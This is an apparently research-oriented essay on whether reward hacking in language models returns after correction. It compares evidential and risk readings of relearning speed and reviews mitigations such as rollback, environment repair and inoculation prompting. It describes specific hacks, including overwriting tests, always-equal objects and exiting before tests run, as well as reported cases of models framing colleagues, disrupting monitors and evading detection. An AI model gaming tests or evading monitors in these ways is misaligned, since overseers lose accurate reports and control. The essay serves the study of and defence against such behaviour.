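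The variety of training tasks may also matter. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model in which thinking about reward competes with habits that score well without it. In this model, reward-seeking can dominate after training on diverse enough tasks, even if it starts out much less probable. This is probably because reward-seeking is reinforced in every environment, while each habit is reinforced only where it works. If real models behave like this, lowering the starting rate of reward-seeking protects less as developers add more kinds of tasks. But this is a hypothesis from a simplified model, and the partial transfer that Yudelson and Ivanov saw after fairly diverse training gives it little support.

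### Many exposures in continual learning

In continual learning, a model keeps learning from new data or experience after its initial training, ideally without losing what it learned before. For example, a developer might update a coding model every week on tasks from its customers.

A correction to a continually updated model has to survive every later update, so even a loophole that rarely appears is likely to appear over many updates. If each weekly update has an independent 5% chance of including a loophole that rewards the old hack, the chance of at least one exposure in 52 updates is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%.

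The effects of several exposures can also add up. In the idealized formula, each one adds to the logit. Suppose a corrected model hacks 1% of the time, and every exposure raises its logit by 1, with nothing pushing it down in between:

| Exposures | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking rate | 1% | 2.7% | 7% | 17% | 36% | 60% |

A developer who tested the model after one exposure would see hacking rise from 1% to 2.7%, which could easily pass for noise in a test with a few hundred questions. The correction would look durable, but four more exposures of the same size would leave the model hacking on most tasks. A single measurement after a fixed amount of retraining is a poor guide to the risk in a model that keeps learning.

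Updates on clean tasks, which have no loopholes, may undo some of this. If 5% of updates expose the model to a loophole and each raises the hack's logit by 1, the other updates need to lower it by only about 0.053 on average to cancel the rise. Whether they do depends on the hack. Clean tasks should discourage a hack that replaces honest work, but they don't discourage overwriting the tests alongside a real attempt. If a hack is already rare, the model also seldom tries it during clean training, so there are few failed attempts to penalize.

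The order of the updates can matter too. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that the results of training on a changing mix of objectives can depend on how easily the model can tell the environments apart. The model may learn a conditional policy, in which it behaves differently in each kind of environment, or it may go through strategy churn, in which strategies keep replacing one another as the training changes.

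A conditional policy and strategy churn would both undermine a correction, but they would look different on the developer's usual test. With a conditional policy, a model could stay honest on tasks that resemble its corrective training and hack on those that resemble the loopholes. The two kinds of training would then hardly interfere with each other, and the hacking rate on the test might remain low throughout. With strategy churn, the rate would rise after each exposure to loopholes and fall after each correction. *An Emergent Mirage* described repeated cycles of this kind in misaligned models, though not in reward hackers.

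Repeated cycles of exposure and correction might also make the hack easier to relearn each time. In Zhou's experiment, a model relearned partly forgotten facts somewhat faster than it learned new ones. If that carries over to hacking, a model that has been through several cycles could return to hacking faster than one corrected only once, even if both started with the same residual rate of hacking. Zhou tested only one round of relearning, so it is unclear whether relearning would get faster with each cycle.

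Direct measurements of repeated exposure to hackable environments are hard to find. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training on one or more tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They examined how training history shapes an agent's behavior in new environments, not how quickly a removed behavior returns. A closer test would alternate hackable environments, corrective training and clean tasks several times, and record the hacking rate after every update. Running a control through the same sequence without the earlier hacking phase would show how much of each return comes from the model's history and how much from the new rewards.

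## Cases in which the two readings disagree

Few researchers hold either reading in its pure form. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* comes closest to the evidential reading, stating that "a secret that returns in one gradient step was not removed". *UNO* treats relearning as a sign of leftover information only when the treated model recovers significantly more than the control. He et al. are closer to the risk reading, and Che et al. use retraining both as evidence and to assess risk.

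If a corrected model relearns reward hacking much faster than its control and will be trained a lot more, that is a bad sign under both readings. Other combinations are harder to judge.

### The control relearns just as fast

Suppose a corrected model cheats half the time after ten steps of retraining, and so does a never-trained control. On the evidential reading, there is no sign of a leftover disposition, but on the risk reading, the model is still dangerous.

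Both conclusions hold, because they are about different quantities. Let r_c(n) be the corrected model's cheating rate after n units of retraining, and r_0(n) the control's. Then:

r_c(n) = r_0(n) + [r_c(n) − r_0(n)]

The left side is the total risk, which is 50% here. The term in brackets is the part of that risk due to the model's history, and it is close to zero.

The insecure-code experiment by He and colleagues includes an actual case of this disagreement. After 18,000 examples, the self-recognition model's total rate of harmful answers was 25.7%, but history contributed −0.8 percentage points. For the model corrected by supervised fine-tuning, history contributed −11.7 points. History includes both the bad training and the correction, so its contribution can be negative even when a leftover disposition remains, if the correction outweighs it.

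A control can learn to hack quickly because it already has most of what it needs. Wu and Tang looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to three concepts, including taking a shortcut. They compared the model before reinforcement learning with versions trained with and without access to the tests. Each direction in the trained versions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with its counterpart in the original model, where 1 means the directions are identical. So the model had these concepts before it hacked, and training presumably changed how it used them.

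### Slow relearning with a disposition that remains

Suppose the corrected model relearns slowly on the developer's test but still cheats in situations that nobody tested. A developer who goes by speed alone would wrongly conclude that the correction probably removed the disposition, and one who puts the relearning curve into the risk formula would wrongly conclude that the model is fairly safe.

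In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed how a standard test can miss a disposition. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest chat. The model then almost never gave a misaligned answer to the usual open-ended questions. When a system prompt asked it to format its answers as Python strings, a format resembling the insecure-code data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt.

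That rate is still low, so the later training had removed most of the misaligned behavior. The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data in a single round of training. With 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions and 25% of the time with the coding prompt. Dubiński and colleagues didn't measure relearning speed, so they don't show that such a model would relearn slowly.

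A slow curve may also reflect the retraining data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a model that unlearned some facts and was then trained on harmless text. Text with a similar sentence structure restored the forgotten keywords in a few updates, while text on the same topic restored nothing even after many steps.

In this case, the worry about a leftover disposition is the better guide. The risk formula can cover this case, but only if the test prompts resemble the tasks the model will get. If 10% of those tasks looked like the coding prompt and the rest like the usual questions, the 90% model's misalignment rate would be up to 2.9%, about seven times the rate on the standard test. The developer could only do that calculation if they knew about the trigger. Anthropic's hack-trained model, which looked aligned whenever it saw no grader, had a trigger that an ordinary conversation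 would never contain.

### A model that nobody will retrain

If a developer corrects a model, keeps its weights private and never trains it again, relearning speed matters only as evidence of what the model might do on untried prompts. The evidential reading is therefore right in this case.

Che and colleagues point out that the worst behavior testers find by trying prompts is only a lower bound on the worst the model would do. They compare retraining to designing a building for loads several times greater than it should ever bear. Their retraining attacks also needed fewer passes through the model than the best prompt attacks.

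But if a never-trained control relearns just as fast, the developer learns almost nothing about this particular model and is left with ordinary tests.

The developer should also be sure that nothing will change the model's behavior. Someone may steal the weights and retrain them, and a model with a memory can pick up a hack without any training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row. The solution was hidden where they could find it, and notes carried over between games. Models often needed several games to discover the hack, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Some of this may be selection, because models were likely more inclined to hack in the runs that contain one hack.

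Suppose a frozen model has a 2% chance of discovering a hack on each task and uses it on every task after that. Over 100 tasks, it would cheat about 57 times. If it forgot the hack after each task, it would cheat about twice. Retraining the weights doesn't measure hacking that returns through memory, so the developer would need to test the model with its memory switched on.

### A return that is quickly corrected

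In the last case, cheating comes back fast, but another short round of training stops it again. On the evidential reading, the speed of both changes suggests that the disposition to cheat survived the correction and that the honest behavior survived the retraining. The network may contain both, and a little training may be enough to determine which one appears.

On the risk reading, the harm depends mostly on how soon somebody notices. Suppose the owner has a chance d of catching each cheat, and the model completes another T tasks before the repair is finished. If r is the cheating rate and the model stays in use long enough, the expected number of cheats is:

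1/d + rT

The first term is the number of cheats up to the one that the owner catches, and it doesn't depend on r. The table shows the total for a repair that takes 200 tasks and one that takes 2,000:

| Chance of catching each cheat | Cheating rate | Total, short repair | Total, long repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 110 | 200 |
| 1% | 40% | 180 | 900 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1,010 | 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 40% | 1,080 | 1,800 |

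When repair is quick, better detection prevents far more damage than a lower cheating rate would. The risk reading therefore gives the more useful conclusion, but fast relearning isn't equally bad for every owner. It may do little harm to a company that checks the code its model writes every day, but even a quick repair would come too late where one act of cheating could do irreversible damage.

He and colleagues' published results don't include a second correction, so it is uncertain how quick the repair would be. Cleaning the data may not be enough. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking mixed with harmless examples raised the model's score on a 100-point hacking scale from 20.9 to 63.5. Leaving out 151 of the demonstrations changed the score by only 0.2 points.

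### Whether the environment is to blame

One objection to the risk reading is that it treats faults in the training environments as faults in the model. If any model would learn to cheat from a loophole, the developer should fix the loophole.

Some evidence supports this. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that easier coding problems alone made hacking slower to develop and less common. Extending training from 400 to 800 steps barely changed the hacking rates, so the easier problems had not merely delayed hacking.

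*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares the same two models in both kinds of environment. Developers had trained each to follow a set of rules, which were simply assigned in one case and grounded in values in the other. Both rarely hacked before reinforcement learning. Here are their later hacking rates on a coding benchmark whose tests conflict with the task:

| Rules | After ordinary coding training | After training that rewarded hacks |
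|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 0.5% | 52% |
| Grounded in values | 6.4% | 13% |

Most of the first model's hacking came from the environments. But the same environments produced four times as much hacking in one model as in the other, so the model matters too. Which model hacks more also changes between the columns, so we can't attribute a fixed share of the hacking to the model.

Fixing every loophole may also be impossible. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers collected the exploits a model had found in its reward model, the network that scored its answers. They trained a new reward model to resist those exploits and restarted the model's training. As before, the model's scores on a separate test rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing, and most of the exploits were new.

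The risk reading doesn't need to blame anyone, since the developer can work on either the model's relearning curves or its exposure.

### Whether suppression and removal are distinct

The evidential reading faces a different objection, which is that there may be no sharp line between suppressing a disposition and removing it.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three levels of unlearning. At the lowest, the model no longer gives the unwanted output under ordinary prompts. At the next, its internal representation of the material is weaker. At the highest, it is equivalent, in both outputs and internals, to a model trained from scratch without the material. Another survey, *SoK* (2025), describes full and irreversible erasure as hard to guarantee and suppression as the more practical aim.

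If removal means the highest level, hardly any corrected model will meet that standard. The prior probability that something remains is then close to 1, so we can't learn much more from relearning speed.

*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) measures how much image classifiers retain of a class of picture they have unlearned. The researchers put the original model's internal features for that class back into the treated model, one layer at a time, and measured how far its accuracy recovered each time. A recovery shows that the later layers can still use the features, even if the earlier layers no longer produce them.

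Another measure is the distance from a model retrained without the material. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measures this distance by KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. On a standard unlearning benchmark, models trained to make the unwanted answers less likely ended up 0.7 to 1.2 from the retrained model, compared with about 0.1 for models trained to restore its predictions. But the models in the first group were far away partly because they had forgotten too much, as some of Kaleem's unlearned models had. A large distance therefore doesn't necessarily mean that much of the disposition is left.

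So the evidential reading still holds despite the objection, but its conclusion is vaguer. Fast relearning, compared with a good control, can suggest that one model retains more of the old mechanism than another. It can't show whether the mechanism was removed unless someone has first defined removal.

### Training to improve the measurement

Any measure of cheating or relearning becomes less informative once developers train their models to score well on it. In He and colleagues' experiment on Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent produced the lowest cheating rate among the main methods, 0.6%, because the model answered almost nothing properly. It got 0.7% of the hinted questions right, compared with 48.1% for PEARL.

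The same can happen with relearning speed. In Che and colleagues' tests, TAR made models more resistant to retraining than the other unlearning methods did, but the TAR models' writing was often not fluent.

I think training specifically for slow relearning does more damage to the evidential reading. Suppose reward hacking returns slowly 90% of the time when the disposition was truly removed and 10% of the time when it survived. Starting from even odds, a slow return lowers the probability that the disposition survived to 10%. If the developer trains for slow relearning, and surviving dispositions then return slowly 80% of the time, the same result lowers that probability only to 47%.

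On the risk reading, slower relearning is a real gain on the route the developer tested, however the training achieved it. But the developer can no longer use that result to predict how fast the model would relearn reward hacking by other routes. Keeping some retraining data out of the correction and using it only for the final test would help, but only until someone starts choosing corrections by their results on that test.

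### Having a disposition and being ready to acquire one

The most fundamental objection to separating the two readings is that they describe the same thing. If a disposition is just what a model would do under certain conditions, a model that would cheat after ten steps of training is already disposed to cheat.

The idea behind this is the simple conditional analysis (*Dispositions*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006), under which an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. For example, a glass is disposed to break when struck because it would break if someone struck it.

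The philosopher Martin offered a counterexample to the simple analysis in 1994. A dead electrical wire is attached to a device, an electro-fink, that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live. The simple analysis counts the wire as live even before this happens, because it would carry current if touched, but at that point the wire seems to be dead.

Reinforcement learning with loopholes resembles the electro-fink because the same tasks give the model a chance to cheat and then make it more likely to cheat. But the electro-fink acts before the current flows, while a training update comes after the model's first attempts. Those attempts therefore show what the model was like before the update, which is a reason to record them separately.

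Choi and Gundersen defend the simple analysis. They would say that the wire is disposed to conduct while the device is attached, and lacks only the disposition to conduct when touched without the device. By this reasoning, two copies of a language model with identical parameters could differ in their disposition to cheat because one of them is about to enter a hackable environment. That is odd if we want to know what a correction did to the model, but it is quite close to what matters on the risk reading.

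Lewis held that an object's dispositions depend only on its intrinsic properties. On his analysis, the object must have an intrinsic property that lasts long enough to help cause the result. If we take that property to be the model's full set of parameters, retraining changes it, so an honest model is not disposed to cheat, however quickly it would learn to.

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) draws a similar boundary. It treats a language model as the function its parameters define, and prompts and sampling methods as background conditions. By this definition, a hack that appears under a new prompt belongs to the same model, while one that appears after retraining belongs to a different model. But the paper calls this boundary largely conventional, to be judged by how useful it is for testing. Someone who studies models that customers keep retraining could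 reasonably draw it elsewhere.

A leftover mechanism is more like a fragile glass in packing material. The glass wouldn't break if struck, but many philosophers say it is still fragile and that the packing only masks this. Fast relearning could mean that retraining removed something that was masking an existing disposition to reward hack, or that it created a new disposition. The evidential reading is an attempt to determine which happened.

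In a corrected model, though, the packing that prevents cheating is part of the model itself, and philosophers disagree about such cases. Choi argues that a glass is not fragile if something in the glass itself would destroy its fragile structure whenever someone struck it. Clarke, Fara and others have criticized this view. If Choi is right, a model whose own parameters reliably block cheating has no disposition to cheat, even if the whole mechanism for cheating remains. Researchers who take the evidential reading would then be wrong to call what they are looking for a "hidden disposition", but the mechanism would be just as worth finding.

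The readings come closer together if dispositions have degrees. Manley and Wasserman say that an object is disposed to do M in condition C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. Vetter drops the condition and counts all relevant cases. If these include cases in which somebody has briefly retrained the model, a model that relearns faster is more disposed to cheat. A standard difficulty for such accounts is how to weight the cases. The expected rate of cheating already weights each kind of training by the share of copies that go through it.

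There may be no definite speed of relearning at which a model counts as already having a disposition to cheat, rather than being ready to acquire one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief discusses the suggestion that we implicitly believe whatever we could quickly derive from our explicit beliefs, such as that there are fewer than eleven planets. Speed comes in degrees, so this gives no sharp boundary between believing something and merely being able to work it out. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* accepts in-between cases, in which it is not quite right to say either that a person has a belief or that they lack it. A corrected model that needs two examples to start cheating again could similarly be in between having the disposition and lacking it.

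A readiness to acquire a tendency is itself a tendency, but a different one, because it appears when someone trains the model and results in a changed model. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) uses a related idea when it counts a pretrained model's capability as relevant to a task if a comparatively tiny amount of fine-tuning can adapt it to that task. By that standard, almost any good coding model, including the never-trained control, has capabilities relevant to overwriting tests. If we called this readiness a disposition to cheat, the control would have it too, and we would need another word for whatever a history of cheating had added.

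## What each reading recommends for correcting reward hacking

A developer who catches a model reward hacking has to decide what to do about it, whether or not a readiness to relearn counts as a disposition. The developer has the most options while still training the model.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

In February 2026, Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning when it noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. The model did this even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training and returned to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before it learned this behavior, then changed the environments to keep the model from learning it again.

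The rollback discarded three days of training, including any useful skills the model had gained in that time. But Anthropic didn't have to work out whether a correction had suppressed the habit or removed it, because the restored model had not yet learned it and was in effect the same as a control that had never been trained into it.

Rolling back doesn't make a model slow to learn the hack. If the same environments still reward it, the restored model will probably learn it again, so rolling back without fixing those environments mostly just delays the hack's return.

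An experiment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much longer hacking takes to appear when a developer restarts training instead of correcting the model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open coding model, on contest problems with three loopholes in the tests. Hacking set in after 164 steps. In a later phase, they rewarded only real success for 80 steps, which suppressed the hacking. When they restored the faulty tests, hacking returned in 22 steps. A developer who had gone back to the start would have had about seven times as long before hacking set in, but would have lost all the honest progress made in training.

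That is a good argument for rollback on the risk reading. The 22 steps are weaker evidence of a remaining disposition, because the corrected model had also had more coding practice and may have started with a higher residual rate of hacking. But Beigi and colleagues had other evidence that something survived. They gave the model finished solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it and what the tests failed to check. The model still answered these questions well while the true reward was keeping its hacking down. This may reflect knowledge of how to cheat rather than a tendency to do it, but it probably helped the hacking return.

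Results on the same questions also make it harder to choose a checkpoint to go back to. The model got better at answering them before it hacked often, and checkpoints that scored well but rarely hacked later hacked often. The last checkpoint with a low hacking rate may therefore be too late in training. A developer could retrain copies of several checkpoints on the hackable tasks to see how quickly each learns to hack, then go back to one from before that learning speeds up.

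Rollback can also undo side effects of hacking. Richard Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) report in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that Anthropic's hack-trained model launched its simulated attacks only after that training.

The restored model may still need safety training, as the original did in He and colleagues' insecure-code experiment. Rollback also requires a suitable checkpoint, which a company that downloaded the finished model usually doesn't have.

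### Repairing the environments

Removing loopholes makes a model less likely to encounter training that rewards hacking, but it does not change how quickly the model would relearn to hack if it did. Reducing exposure can still be enough. In the earlier example of models A and B, the fast relearner was the safer choice as long as fewer than about 13% of copies went through the bad retraining.

Repairs can take a lot of work. During the month-long freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments, rewrote much of the system that ran them, and required every reward to follow an agreed specification. It had also found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its intentions, making later hacking harder to catch.

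A repair should cover tasks that no honest solution can pass and tasks with obvious loopholes. Anthropic found that both kinds contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior. That finding fits the reward-gap formula and the slower hacking on easier problems in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*.

Counting closed loopholes can exaggerate the benefit of closing them. When Beigi and colleagues blocked some of the loopholes, their models switched to the ones that still earned reward. If every task has three loopholes and the developer closes two, every task is still hackable.

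A fall in hacking after a repair doesn't prove that the repair worked. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes several long runs in which a model learned to hack, its reward collapsed to almost nothing, and it then learned to hack again more reliably. Golechha and colleagues have no explanation for this. A developer who repaired the environments just before such a collapse could easily credit the repair for the fall in hacking, so it helps to continue a second copy of the run without the repair.

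On the risk reading, repairing the developer's own training environments is usually the first priority for its next round of training, because nearly every later copy of the model benefits. This doesn't fix the environments that customers build. It also doesn't show whether the model still has a disposition to cheat, which matters if the model might hack on prompts that nobody has tested.

### More corrective training, on more kinds of tasks

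The best-known evidence that corrective training can be too narrow comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025). They took a pretrained Anthropic model and told it about ways to fool coding tests, either in the prompt or through further training on invented documents. They then used reinforcement learning on some of the company's real coding environments to teach it to use these hacks, which included an object that compares as equal to anything and a command that ends the program before the tests run. The model then also misbehaved on evaluations unrelated to coding.

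Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but the model still misbehaved on agentic tasks, in which it uses tools and acts over many steps. More varied safety training worked better. On the evidential reading, the chat training had left a disposition that the chat tests couldn't detect. On the risk reading, the misbehavior rate measured in chat was wrong for much of the work the model might do, even before any retraining.

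Golechha and colleagues at AISI repeated the hacking stage with open models. Most of the models learned to hack, but this didn't consistently lead to other misbehavior. One version of Olmo 7B, trained on about 70,000 documents describing the hacks, framed a colleague in 65% of the cases that tested for this but disrupted a monitor in only 4%. Models may therefore differ greatly in how much they need broad corrective training.

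Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced a similar gap in Claude 4, whose safety training consisted mostly of chats without tools. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and compared several kinds of further training:

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
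| Similar dilemmas, with the model declining to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data look least like the test, but they produced the best results on a separate, broader assessment of behavior. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on close copies of a test can hide misalignment without reducing it much elsewhere. This is a reason to correct a reward-hacking model on several kinds of tasks and keep other kinds only for testing. Otherwise, a low rate of reward hacking after correction may show only that the model has learned to recognize the test.

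The improvements also lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behavior. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in environments that reward it.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* tested that harder case. Its models had learned rules from a written constitution that forbade gaming evaluations, but they still learned to hack. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution on other tasks during the hackable stage didn't reduce the hacking. Monitors also caught fewer hacks from these models than from one without the constitution training, so a relapse could go unnoticed for longer.

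The same study shows why a delay in learning bad behavior is hard to interpret. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded harmful answers to requests disguised as math problems. Halfway through, models trained on the constitution gave such answers 60% of the time and the original model 82%, but by the end the rates were about the same. Models trained on a version of the constitution without the rule against harm showed about the same delay, so it apparently came from training on a constitution in general rather than from that rule.

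Some corrections do last. In one case from the study's review of earlier work, the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under later training for capabilities. But in another, a small share of conflicting data erased what a model had learned from documents about good behavior. More corrective training seems most worthwhile when it covers situations the first round missed and the next stage of training won't reward the opposite behavior. If that stage has many loopholes, closing them is probably a better use of effort.

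### Changing what a hack teaches the model

Developers can't fix a loophole that nobody has found. Some methods are therefore designed to stop the habit of reward hacking from spreading to ordinary use, on the assumption that training will reward a few hacks.

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that requests or permits the bad behavior, then removes it before the model is used. If the model hacks because the prompt allows it, training puts less pressure on it to hack by default. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) illustrates this with harmless traits, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters, with a prompt that asked for Spanish. Under a neutral prompt, capitalized English answers soon became very probable, while the probability of Spanish answers in ordinary letters leveled off early.

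Results for reward hacking are mixed. In *Countdown-Code*, the training prompt explained how to override the checking function. Two Qwen models did so nearly 100% of the time during training, but almost never once the researchers removed the explanation. *Steering RL Training* found only modest protection, with some loss of performance and large differences between runs. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation greatly reduced the spread of misalignment, but Golechha and colleagues didn't find such a clear benefit. Their models framed a colleague and disrupted a monitor most often after training with inoculation prompts.

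Inoculated behavior can also return without retraining. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen models on bad advice under a prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the malicious prompt. Milder prompts, such as one about risky advice, also raised the rate. A prompt's effect depended more on how closely the model's internal activity matched its activity during training than on how closely the prompt's wording matched the training prompt.

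That makes triggers hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues found that even benign system prompts, such as an instruction to be direct and honest, could bring out misaligned answers in an inoculated GPT-4.1. Training a model on its own answers reduced the problem. In one experiment, the original inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after such training and 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers.

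O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid accidental triggers by inventing a token to mark contexts where unsafe behavior was allowed. They taught a 120-billion-parameter model the token's meaning before training the model on risky advice. The model then gave such advice in 21% of answers when the token was absent, compared with 49% in a control. But ordinary inoculation prompting worked better, similar prompts still brought out the behavior, and the result didn't hold reliably for smaller and larger models.

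Inoculation deliberately leaves reward hacking available under some prompts. On the evidential reading, the developer would therefore learn little new from a fast return, and it would be more useful to find out which ordinary prompts bring the behavior back. On the risk reading, customers' system prompts matter as well as their training data.

Inoculation may also come too late for a model that has already hacked under its ordinary prompt. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* trained models to mention goblins, first under the default prompt and then under a different one. The first round made the behavior trained in the second spread much more widely. The gap in goblin mentions between the second training prompt and other prompts shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. The study did not correct the models between rounds, so inoculation might work better on a model whose hacking has been corrected.

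An alternative from the same study is to penalize the model during reinforcement learning for drifting away from a reference persona. This cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested and preserved the accuracy gains.

Recontextualization uses one prompt to generate answers and a different one to train on them. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) generated answers under a prompt that asked for honesty, for example, and then trained the model as if the prompt had asked it to lie. The model therefore learned from honest answers to be honest even when prompted to lie. In one test, the reward depended partly on a lie detector that missed 30% of lies. The model trained with recontextualization lied less than one trained the usual way and did better by the intended standard.

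When the detector missed only 5%, however, standard training was slightly better, with lies in 4.4% of answers compared with 6.0% for recontextualization. Recontextualization can also make models a little worse at following instructions. Azarbal and colleagues suspect it may work less well in long training runs, where the model might come to behave the same way under both prompts, though they haven't seen this happen.

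In the 2026 "spillway" experiments, developers give the model a mild desire for a high score on its current task, alongside its desire to be helpful. During training, the desire for a high score may lead the model to hack. When the model is in use, developers state in the prompt that the score is already at its maximum, so this desire should no longer affect its behavior.

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* tested this on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Every training problem had one wrong test, so correct code failed and the model could earn full reward by writing in the expected answers. Here is how often the trained models hacked in the final test:

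| Method | Hacking in the final test |
|---|---|
| Best general inoculation prompt | about 50% |
| Inoculation prompt naming the exact hack | about 0% |
| Spillway | about 10% |
| Spillway without practice examples | about 100% |

The comparison gives the spillway method an unfair advantage. Before reinforcement learning, the spillway model trained on documents about its new motivation and on 200 practice examples, while the inoculated models got no such preparation. The practice examples used the same kind of hack as the later training. A developer who knew the hack that precisely could usually penalize it, which also limits the value of the prompt that reached 0%. The final test had only ten problems. Every training task was broken, so the model learned nothing useful, and the researchers note that the best option in this setting was not to train at all.

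None of these groups seems to have retrained its finished models on hackable tasks under an ordinary prompt to see how fast the hacking returned. An inoculated model may have practiced the hack thousands of times, so it could relearn quickly even if its residual rate is near zero. A useful experiment would compare it with a never-trained control and with a model that learned to hack normally and was then corrected to the same rate. Until someone runs that experiment, a low rate after inoculation supports using the method when training on imperfect rewards, but it is weak evidence that the result will survive more training.

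### When durability training and retesting are worth paying for

PEARL, the most successful durability method in He and colleagues' experiments, needs a stock of cheating answers and extra practice attempts, but it didn't reduce accuracy much. On questions without hints, the PEARL version of GPT-OSS-20B scored 58.7% and the original 57.5%. The PEARL version of Qwen3-4B scored 49.7% and the original 53.8%, but the versions corrected by other methods scored even lower.

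Let M be the number of tasks that all copies of a model will do, and q the share done by copies whose later training rewards the hack. If durability training lowers the hacking rate in those copies from a to b, and each hack does harm h, it prevents harm worth:

qM(a − b)h

Suppose the copies do 10 million tasks, 5% of them after bad retraining, and durability training lowers the hacking rate on that 5% from 35% to 20%. That prevents 75,000 hacks. If finding and fixing each one costs $2, durability training is worth up to $150,000, less the cost of any increase in hacking elsewhere. If nobody will retrain the model, q is zero, so the benefit is also zero.

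On the evidential reading, durability training also makes the relearning test less informative, because slow relearning afterwards may only reflect the training. The developer should therefore run the test on a copy of the model before durability training, when the result can still provide evidence about a hidden disposition. A second test after durability training would then measure the remaining risk.

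Retesting takes less effort and is worth doing after any stage that could have rewarded the hack, including reinforcement learning on new environments and fine-tuning on data the developer hasn't inspected. The test needs enough attempts to detect a small increase. In the continual-learning example, 200 attempts could easily miss the rise from 1% to 2.7%, while 2,000 would probably show it.

Testing also has to include the situations in which a reward hacker would cheat. In its September 2026 assessment of the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no warning of such severe misalignment from its pre-release tests. It has since added a hacking exercise that contains a configuration error and can't be solved within the permitted limits. For a corrected reward hacker, the equivalent would be a coding task with a visible grader that no honest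 answer can satisfy.

A short relearning run can reveal changes that even a good ordinary test misses. Suppose one stage of training raises a model's hacking rate from 0.01% to 0.5%. A test of 200 attempts would probably find no more than one hack at either rate. But in reinforcement learning with 256 answers per step, the model would try the hack about once every 39 steps at the lower rate and more than once per step at the higher one, so it should relearn much sooner at the higher rate. The developer can do the relearning run on a copy, delete the copy, and decide whether to correct the real model before the next stage.

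Each situation calls for a different mix of these measurements and actions:

| Situation | Measurement to take | Action it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Hacking rate on varied tasks, with visible graders and some tasks that have no honest solution; relearning speed compared with a never-trained control | If the model relearns much faster than the control, search harder for triggers or return to an earlier checkpoint. If not, rely on the ordinary tests and skip durability training. |
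| More reinforcement learning planned | Every attempted hack, including those in correct answers; relearning curves for the current model and earlier checkpoints on the same hackable tasks | Repair the environments first. Roll back if an earlier checkpoint learns the hack much more slowly, and retest after every stage. |
| Open to customer fine-tuning | Several relearning runs with a small share of cheating data, with clean data and with a careless grader | Train for durability if hacking rises within the amounts of training customers use. Check their graders and retest their models before use. |
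| Released as weights | Average hacking rate across likely kinds of retraining, and the highest rate under any plausible one | Choose the model with the lower expected harm and state which retraining the correction withstands. Withhold the weights if the highest rate could cause a disaster. |
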